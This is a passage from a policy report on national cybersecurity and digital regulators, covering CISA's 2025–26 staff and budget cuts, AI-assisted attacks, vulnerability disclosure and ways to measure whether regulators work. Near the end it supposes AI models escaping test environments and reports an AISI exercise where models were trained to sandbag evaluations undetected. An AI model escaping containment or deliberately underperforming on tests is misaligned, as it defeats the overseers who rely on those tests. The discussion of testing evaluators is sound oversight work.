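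American law has the strongest protection, on paper, for companies that report incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Regulators can't punish a company using information they obtained solely from its report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit. If a company fails to report, the government can subpoena it, and the company loses much of this protection for whatever it then hands over.

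None of this applies until CISA finishes the detailed rule. The agency was still considering public comments in January 2026 (Gottumukkala, 2026, *Testimony of Dr. Madhu Gottumukkala*) and was finalising the rule in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Companies that share technical warnings voluntarily have relied on a separate 2015 law, which lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it.

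A new agency would do best to separate responders from inspectors and to write the American protection into law from the start. The regulator should receive the basic incident report, so that a company can't hide a breach by calling the responders. The regulator should have to gather its own evidence for a fine, without using what responders saw while repairing the network.

### CISA since January 2025

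CISA's main legal duties have hardly changed since January 2025, but it has far fewer people to carry them out. Published staffing figures seem to conflict because some count people and others count funded jobs.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,387 | People |
| December 2025 | 2,389 | People |
| February 2026 | 2,341 | People |
| June 2026 | About 2,200 | People |
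| Starting point for the 2027 budget | 3,732 and 3,294 | Positions and full-time equivalents |
| 2027 budget proposal | 2,865 and 2,528 | Positions and full-time equivalents |

The first two figures come from a chart that a Democratic congressman entered into the record of a January hearing, described in CyberScoop's *Lawmakers probe CISA leader over staffing decisions* (2026). They show a loss of 998 people, or 29%, in less than a year. The June figure comes from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, in CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026). Starting figures of about 3,300 probably refer to full-time equivalents, which exclude most vacant jobs.

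In May Mullin said that CISA was "down 1,100 people". The Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown* (2026) presented this as a result of that spring's government shutdown. But losing 1,100 of 2,341 people would have left about 1,240, which conflicts with the figure Mullin gave in June. The 1,100 fits the total loss since January 2025.

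Transfers explain little of the decline in staff. About 70 people moved to other parts of the Department of Homeland Security and about 30 moved into the agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices* (2026). Most of the others who left took buyouts or early retirement, or lost their jobs.

#### The furlough and the missing director

The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, ran out of money on 14 February 2026 and stayed partly closed for 76 days. CISA planned to keep 888 people at work without pay and send the other 1,453 home. If it kept to that plan throughout, it lost about 77,000 working days.

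During the DHS shutdown, CISA staff could still respond to imminent threats and maintain the list of exploited vulnerabilities, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (2026) noted. But the shutdown plan barred them from writing new guidance and required them to stop work on the incident-reporting rule. Grassley (2026), a Republican senator, cited the acting director's warning that CISA would be unable to scan for weaknesses before attackers used them. A budget law for an operational agency should therefore protect preventive work as well as emergency response, because finding a flaw early may prevent an emergency.

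CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term. The first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew after months of waiting. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). The second nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, had his hearing on 19 November and promised senators an analysis of the agency's gaps. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on his nomination, which can delay a vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

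The vacancy affects hiring. Mullin wants 2,800 staff, about 600 more than in June, but he said rebuilding the workforce would take about a year after a director is confirmed, according to HSToday's *DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce After Director Confirmation*. CISA has started some hiring before then. It announced plans in March to recruit more than 300 people, and in September it was preparing to bring in about 250.

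#### The 2027 budget proposal

Trump's proposal would cut about $707 million from CISA's programmes. Transfers and other adjustments would reduce the net cut to $386 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This would leave CISA with a total of $2.49 billion, according to the defence technology association AFCEA. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) warns that the administration wrote its request before Congress had settled the 2026 budget, so the size of the cut depends on a provisional baseline.

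The proposal to remove 867 positions would still leave room to hire the planned 600 people. The remaining 2,865 positions would be about 665 more than CISA's headcount in June, and just enough for Mullin's target. The cut would mainly prevent the agency from returning to its old size.

The cuts to particular services would be more noticeable. The administration would reduce penetration tests, in which CISA's staff try to break into an operator's network with permission, from about 400 a year to about 160. CISA would also lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities, and the whole division that runs partnerships with outsiders. But spending on equipment to monitor federal networks would rise by $66 million.

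#### The administration's reasons

The White House says it wants to return CISA to its "core mission" of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. In its budget document, it accuses the agency of having been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation’s critical systems", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The accusation refers to CISA's work with technology companies against election misinformation in 2020. In his January testimony, Gottumukkala said the agency needed a more skilled workforce, "not a larger one". Mullin wants states to do more, using money saved at CISA.

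The stated reasons for cutting CISA don't explain the scale of the cuts. The agency lost about 1,000 people, while the election security team that the budget would abolish has 14. Cutting penetration tests and field advisers also reduces the protection of critical infrastructure, which is part of CISA's core mission. By June the administration had not proposed moving any of the savings to the states. A government is entitled to narrow an agency's work, and Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* notes that some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts.

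#### Lost services and predicted harm

Some losses are well documented. CISA ended its funding for outside election security programmes and stopped much of its support for state and local election officials, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*. CISA also stopped funding the main centre that state and local governments use to share cyber warnings. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the council that let companies and officials discuss threats in private, though by September 2026 CISA was setting up a new structure. The department also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had studied Log4Shell, while the board was investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

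The effect on security is much less certain. In June, *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) said that the cuts were leaving the country vulnerable to attackers with AI tools. Former officials and industry sources told Axios that CISA could no longer prepare utilities and banks for such attacks. These are informed predictions, some from anonymous sources, and nobody has publicly traced a successful attack to CISA's loss of staff.

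CISA says that in 2025 it supported more than 4,000 victims and triaged over 30,000 incidents. Without comparable figures for earlier years, we can't tell whether this was an improvement or a decline.

On 20 August 2026 five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate how CISA's workforce has changed over five years and how this has affected the agency's work and the operators it serves (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). They also asked what data CISA uses to plan its staffing and whether its hiring strategy fits its duties. In October CISA announced a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Both reviews should have come before the cuts. At the January hearing, Gottumukkala would not say whether the agency had ever studied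 how many people it needed.

### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they used existing methods. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

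Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, though the regulator's count can't show how many. An agency facing such an increase needs software to sort routine reports and a reserve of trained people from other departments.

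If familiar precautions stop nearly all of these attacks, the most useful work is persuading thousands of operators to take them. This makes the proposed cuts to CISA's tests and field advisers badly timed. Axios reported that CISA did not receive initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did, and that it had not replaced its chief AI officer. In Britain, the Cabinet Office says two pilots of defensive AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

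A national cybersecurity agency needs enough investigators to establish quickly whether a failure is an attack, because operators respond differently to a hacker and a faulty update. *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reports that outages hit Microsoft, American aviation and major banks in November, and that officials insisted there had been no coordinated attack.

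#### Two discoveries about cryptography

Agencies then had to assess two mathematical discoveries within a week. On 30 November Anthropic published results that its Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. One was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found that the attack did not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main US standards for lattice cryptography. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

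The other discovery concerns older cryptography still in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The NCSC, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

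The agencies' responses were quick and mostly consistent. They also kept the two discoveries separate, which mattered because a manager who confused them might have delayed moving to the standards the agencies recommended. Outsiders can check the reassurance about lattices because Anthropic published its papers, but they have to take the assessment of the older algorithms on trust.

Replacing the older algorithms will take much longer than assessing the discovery. As with Log4Shell, each organisation must first find out which of its products contain the affected code, and some will have to wait for a supplier to update them. The NSA can press the operators of the most sensitive networks, but helping civilian departments, hospitals and water companies is largely CISA's job. CISA's success will depend on scanning and outreach, which it has less capacity to provide.

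### Inside or outside an intelligence service

The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so it can draw on government mathematicians and secret information about hackers. This probably helped it to judge an unpublished cryptographic discovery within days. CISA and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, are in civilian departments. A civilian agency can publish more of its work and may win foreign companies' trust more easily, but it has to ask the intelligence services for much of what they know.

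The hardest conflict arises when a government learns of a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The defenders want to tell the manufacturer, while the spies may want to use the flaw to enter a foreign computer. The NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw called EternalBlue for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that its tools had been stolen. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw on computers that lacked Microsoft's fix and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

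The risk of keeping a flaw secret grows with time. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to 20%, the chance would be about 67%. Governments that set their policies before 2026 should therefore review how long they keep flaws secret.

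Britain and the United States both have a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. Under the British procedure, which GCHQ published in 2018, officials start from the position that they should disclose. The head of the NCSC chairs the senior oversight committee, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent judge, oversees the process. The American procedure brings several departments together, but the NSA provides its secretariat. Neither country publishes enough about individual decisions to show how often officials choose disclosure.

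China goes much further in giving the state early knowledge of flaws. Since September 2021 its rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told it about the Log4Shell flaw. Researchers have good reason not to report a flaw if they expect the state's hackers to learn of it before the manufacturer can fix it.

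A country with enough experts should prefer a civilian cybersecurity agency, with some staff cleared to work alongside the intelligence services, but a small country with few specialists may have to place its agency inside one of those services. In either case, the law should require the government to disclose security flaws unless a committee decides otherwise, and should give the head of the cybersecurity agency a vote on that committee. Any decision to keep a flaw secret should expire after six months unless the committee renews it. When companies and researchers report flaws in confidence, the law should also bar the agency from passing them to anyone who would use them for an attack.

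## Judging whether the body works

In January 2026 CISA's acting head told Congress that capability "is measured by outcomes, not head count", according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is a fair standard, but someone has to measure the outcomes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that CISA had no metrics for its support to the communications sector, according to Defense Daily's *CISA Lacks Metrics To Assess Support For Communications Sector, GAO Says*. Outside assessors, such as auditors, legislators or journalists, often have to work with figures the body collected for another purpose.

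### Activity, compliance and harm

A body's activity, such as opening cases, is different from how companies respond to it and from how much harm the public suffers. A body can open many cases, and companies can obey it, without the public being any safer.

PTAC, which coordinates the EU's Digital Services Act in Latvia, published figures on its activity and on compliance in its *DSC Annual Activity Report 2025*. It received 59 complaints and learned of 497 orders against illegal content, of which recipients had fully carried out 495. But 330 of the orders concerned online gambling, and a blocked gambling site can reopen at a new address, so even this level of compliance may not reduce harm. Measuring harm would require finding out whether Latvians lost less money to illegal sites than before.

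Counts of fines, reports and tests are weak measures of performance because good and bad work can produce the same number. A rise in fines can mean better enforcement or more lawbreaking, and a regulator that deters companies well may fine fewer of them. A published report counts once whether a minister acts on it or never reads it. An institute that tests 30 models may have spent only an hour on each, and if it finds nothing dangerous, the models may be safe or the testers may have missed something.

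Compliance figures can also improve when compliance itself does not. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. Negative audit opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds, according to KPMG's *Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). The platforms may have improved, but they choose their own auditors, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that they defined some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts that X hired another auditor, BDO, after its auditor FTI Consulting criticised it.

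Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less. An assessor should therefore ask who chose and paid the auditor before looking at the audit result.

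### Indicators for each link

The table covers the nine links from a law to compliance, plus the result for the public.

| Link | Indicator | Source of the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Months past the deadline | Official journals, court cases | A law can pass on time and contain no penalties |
| Mandate | Share of duties with a power to enforce them | The statute, read clause by clause | A trivial duty counts as much as a vital one |
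| Money | Budget as a share of the estimated cost of the workload | Accounts, the body's workload estimate | A one-off grant can look like lasting income |
| Staff | Vacancy rate; share of specialists on temporary contracts | Personnel records | Abolishing empty posts lowers the vacancy rate |
| Information | Share of requests that companies answer fully and on time | Case files | Staff may ask only for what companies will readily give |
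| Finding | Share of cases with a finding within a year of opening | Case register | Staff can close hard cases early to meet the target |
| Decision | Time from finding to decision; share of findings acted on | Case register, published decisions | A letter of advice may count as action |
| Appeal | Share of appealed decisions that courts uphold | Court judgments | A body that brings only easy cases rarely loses |
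| Compliance | Share of old orders carried out; repeat violations; time to patch | Return visits, network scans | Fewer visits find fewer repeat violations, and scans miss hidden systems |
| Result | Losses, injuries or hours without service | Surveys, insurers, hospitals | Harm also depends on attackers and technology |

An agency's vacancy rate can fall without any hiring if its positions are cut. With about 2,200 people in 3,732 positions, CISA would have about 41% of them empty. The 2027 budget proposal would cut the positions to 2,865, which would lower the rate to 23% with the same staff. An assessor should ask for the number of people in each specialism and the number of contractors, as well as the vacancy rate.

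Average times to a decision are easy to misread when they leave out cases that are still open. Suppose a regulator opens ten cases and closes four with a finding after four months, while the other six are still open after two years. The median time for closed cases is four months, but the typical case has already taken at least two years. A better measure is the share of cases opened in a given year that had a finding within 12 months of opening, which is 40% in this example.

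For a technical institute, the best measure to use in place of decisions is the share of its findings that a company or minister acted on. The measure should weight findings by severity, because a developer may fix nine small flaws and ignore a serious one whose repair would delay a launch.

The assessor also needs to see the documents. The European Commission refused to release a report on the risks of X's platform, presuming that such reports should stay secret. The European Ombudsman found this to be maladministration because the Commission had not examined the report itself, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. A mandate should give the national audit office access to case files and require the body to publish its case register with the companies' secrets removed.

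### Finding out what the body changed

Random inspections show how common a breach is among all companies, including those that nobody has complained about. If inspectors pick 100 companies at random and find 30 in breach, the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. In March 2026 consumer authorities from 23 EU countries, Iceland and Norway published the results of a joint check of online sales, which found that 30% of traders presented discounts incorrectly (Digital Policy Alert, *Consumer Protection Cooperation Network found 30% of online traders incorrectly referencing discounts*, 2026). That figure is more useful than a count of complaints, but it would apply to the whole market only if the authorities had chosen the traders at random.

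Random selection can also show whether inspections reduce harm. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

Random visits are a poor way to catch the worst offenders. When Duflo and colleagues arranged extra random inspections of factories in Gujarat, average pollution hardly changed, because the regulator's own inspectors already knew which factories to visit. A regulator could choose perhaps a tenth of its inspections at random to measure compliance, and target the rest where it expects violations.

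Before-and-after comparisons are cheaper. Britain runs a central service that scans thousands of public organisations for weaknesses visible from the internet and tells the right people about them. Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer, said that the median time to fix vulnerabilities in public bodies' internet domains had fallen from about 50 days to eight. The figure is his own, reported in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026).

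The improvement is large, but repairs might have become faster anyway, for instance because of better software. An assessor should look for similar organisations without the service to compare. If their repair time fell from 50 days to 30 over the same period, only 22 of the 42 days could be credited to the service.

Introducing a service in stages lets officials compare organisations that have it with those that don't from the start. The British government consists of roughly 465 organisations, too many for a new service to reach at once. Officials could draw lots to decide which half gets it six months earlier, and compare the two halves before the second half joins. The comparison is weaker if the early group passes the service's warnings on to the others. Officials should give the service immediately to any organisation in obvious danger, and leave that organisation out of the comparison.

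Checking whether past orders were carried out requires no statistical analysis, and it can reveal failures that don't show up in a count of orders. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies had missed CISA's deadline for securing their cloud services (Starks 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). CISA calls these orders binding but cannot enforce them.

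### Three audits and what followed

#### British government networks

The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) examined whether the centre of the UK government had given departments support and clear goals, and whether departments had built the skills they needed.

The most revealing evidence came after independent reviewers began checking departments' assessments. Until April 2023 departments assessed themselves, and officials estimated from their answers that 25% of government organisations met minimum standards. Under a new scheme called GovAssure, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. The reviewers found serious weaknesses in basic controls, such as knowing what equipment a department owns and monitoring it for intruders. The auditors concluded that resilience was lower than the government had estimated.

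Australia plans a similar check on its agencies' answers to counter "optimism bias", according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

One in three cyber jobs in British central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. Departments were running at least 228 outdated systems and had no fully funded plan to repair 120 of them. The unit in charge had no framework for measuring whether its three-year-old strategy was working.

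The audit took time to have consequences. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee followed it up in May 2025 and predicted that the government would miss its 2025 target, Computer Weekly reported. The committee said officials had by then identified 319 outdated systems, according to SC Magazine UK. Officials may have found systems that already existed, so the increase from 228 does not necessarily mean that things got worse.

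In January 2026 the UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) admitted that the government could not make all its organisations resilient to known attacks by 2030, as it had promised. The plan created a Government Cyber Unit with over £210 million. Knowlton-Hung credits the audit with forcing the government to rethink how it worked, and says departments' scores are improving, though too slowly for the threat. Work on measuring outdated technology was delayed to autumn 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

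From 2026/27, only NCSC-approved firms can carry out GovAssure reviews, according to UK Government Security's *GovAssure newsletters*. This should make the reviews more reliable, but scores may drop if the new reviewers are stricter. An assessor should have both old and new reviewers examine a few of the same systems before comparing scores from different years.

#### CISA's monitoring programme

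GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) examined a programme through which CISA gives federal agencies tools to monitor their networks. GAO compared the programme's documents with official guidance and surveyed 23 agencies. The programme had met two of its four goals. A satisfaction survey alone would have made it look like a success, because 22 of the agencies said it had helped them reduce known weaknesses. But 21 had not fully put the programme's network security and data protection tools in place.

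GAO made four recommendations in June 2025, and CISA's parent department agreed with all of them. All four were still open in May 2026. The department described work in progress on each, but GAO had not seen enough evidence to close any.

Figures for the whole Department of Homeland Security can make its record look good or bad. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) counts 507 open recommendations, but it also reports that the department had carried out 86% of those made five years earlier, compared with 77% across government. The number of priority recommendations was 39 in both May 2025 and July 2026. Between those dates, the department carried out five, and GAO closed two others as no longer valid and added seven.

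Five years is too long to wait before measuring whether advice about technology has been carried out. A 2025 recommendation on monitoring cloud services may be obsolete by 2030, when it is counted in the five-year implementation rate. Auditors of digital bodies should also publish the share of recommendations carried out within one year, and say which of the outstanding ones matter most.

#### EU competition enforcement

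The European Court of Auditors published its first audit of the European Commission's competition enforcers in November 2020, according to The Star's *Uphill battle for EU antitrust regulators versus big tech* (2020). The auditors thought the Commission had generally used its powers well. But *European Commission needs to scale up antitrust and merger control* explains that the Commission had limited capacity to monitor markets and detect breaches on its own initiative, and had not fully dealt with the problems of digital markets. The auditors also noted that the Commission had not assessed whether its fines, among the highest in the world, deterred companies.

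Less than a month later, the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act, which places duties on the largest platforms before anyone proves that they have harmed competition. The audit supported that approach but could hardly have caused it, since a law of that size takes much longer than a month to draft. In December 2024 the same auditors examined how the Commission pursues breaches of EU law generally and found that it had become better at detecting breaches, but that correcting one could still take years (Table.Media's *EU Court of Auditors* (2024)).

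The British audit seems to have had the clearest effect, probably because a parliamentary committee took it up within months and the government had set itself targets with deadlines that anyone could check. Persistent follow-up also helps, and HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) still tracks government action on committee recommendations from as far back as the 2017–19 session.

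### When success leaves nothing to count

When a public body prevents a catastrophe, there is no event to show that it worked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI incident is 5% a year and a good regulator would halve it. The chance of five incident-free years is then about 77% without the regulator (0.95⁵) and about 88% with it (0.975⁵), so five such years are very weak evidence that the regulator worked.

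More common harms also need careful measurement. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, promised to judge the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill partly by the frequency and cost of future attacks (Kendall (2025)). But the bill requires organisations to report more kinds of incident, so the recorded number will probably rise even if attacks become rarer. The government should survey victims before the new duties begin and again afterwards, with the same questions.

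For catastrophes, an assessor has to test the defences instead. Exercises show whether people can do their jobs under pressure. A good exercise starts without warning at an inconvenient hour and measures how long it takes to reach someone who can order a model to be shut down. The British plan includes routine exercises across government. The main limit of exercises is that organisers can only rehearse disasters they have thought of. A team that knows it is in an exercise may also act more boldly than it would when facing a real company's lawyers.

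Near-miss reports cover events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Since 1976, American pilots have sent such reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. For AI, a near miss might be a model leaving its test environment without doing any damage. Reports can rise because danger has increased or because people are reporting more honestly, so the assessor needs a second source to tell which.

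Suppose developers report 30 escapes in a year, and independent researchers find ten, six of which the developers also reported. If the researchers' ten are typical, developers report about 60% of escapes, and the real total is about 50. This estimate is too low if researchers and developers tend to notice the same obvious cases.

#### Testing the testers

The body's own evaluators should also be tested without knowing when. In 2015, undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints. Screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. The screening agency had been publishing regular counts of the guns it found, but these did not show how many it missed.

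An AI body could test its evaluators by hiding a dangerous ability in some models and mixing them with ordinary ones. AISI ran a similar exercise in 2025. One team trained five models, some of them to perform below their real ability under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify those. Publishing such a result is a good sign in an institute, because it helps others judge how far to trust a test that finds no problem.

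Evaluators are usually tested on only a few planted dangers. If they catch nine of ten, their true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 55% to almost 100%. The planted dangers may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in a future model.

Peer review brings in people from similar bodies abroad, who know where to look. But they depend on what their hosts show them, and may be lenient if they expect their own agency to be reviewed next. In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency called Japan's legal framework for nuclear safety comprehensive, but suggested clarifying the roles of its two safety bodies. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the regulators had been far too close to the industry. Reviewers should choose their own interviewees and publish their report without needing the host's approval.

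If an agency fails these substitute tests, there is good reason to fix it before a real incident. The tests don't give the probability of a catastrophe, but they are much more informative than a year without incidents.

### An agency with powers and no decisions

Suppose a country's Digital Safety Agency has every power in the model clause. After two years it has filled 60 of its 100 posts and made no decisions. Its head asks parliament to double the maximum fine. An assessor works through the table and finds the following.

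| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Law | Passed on time |
| Mandate | A power for every duty |
| Money | Enough for 100 staff; a third of the salary budget unspent |
| Staff | 40% of posts vacant; two of ten lawyers' posts filled |
| Information | Companies answered 26 of 30 requests in full |
| Finding | 12 draft findings, waiting for legal review for 13 months on average |
| Decision | None |
| Appeal | Nothing to appeal |
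| Compliance | No orders to check |

The body's first failure was in staffing. The law, mandate and money are in place, and the investigators have obtained most of what they asked for, but their cases stop when they need a lawyer. The shortage of lawyers is easy to miss in the overall vacancy rate of 40%, but 80% of their posts are empty.

The assessor should still check whether the head is afraid to act. In this case, the 12 files have not reached the head. If they had been through legal review and were waiting for a signature, more lawyers would not help, and the assessor would ask about pressure from ministers or the head's hopes of a second term.

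The next step is to find out why the posts are empty. The agency chose 15 lawyers in two years, but nine had accepted other jobs by the time it made an offer, on average seven months after they applied. Four of the other six turned the job down because of the pay. The agency should first make its offers within a month, which costs nothing, and then see whether it also needs to raise salaries.

Meanwhile the agency can borrow lawyers. If each of the 12 files takes 300 hours of legal work, the total is 3,600 hours. The agency's two lawyers have about 2,800 productive hours a year between them and spend half of those on contracts and other business, so they would need more than two and a half years. Four lawyers on loan for six months would add 2,800 hours. With the 700 hours that the agency's own lawyers could spare in that time, it would finish nearly all the files.

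Doubling the maximum fine would achieve nothing while no company expects to be fined. The agency can better test its powers on the four companies that did not answer fully. It can already fine them for withholding documents, and it should start with the clearest case. If a court rules that the law does not cover the request, the agency's head can take the judgment to parliament and ask for the specific power the agency lacked.
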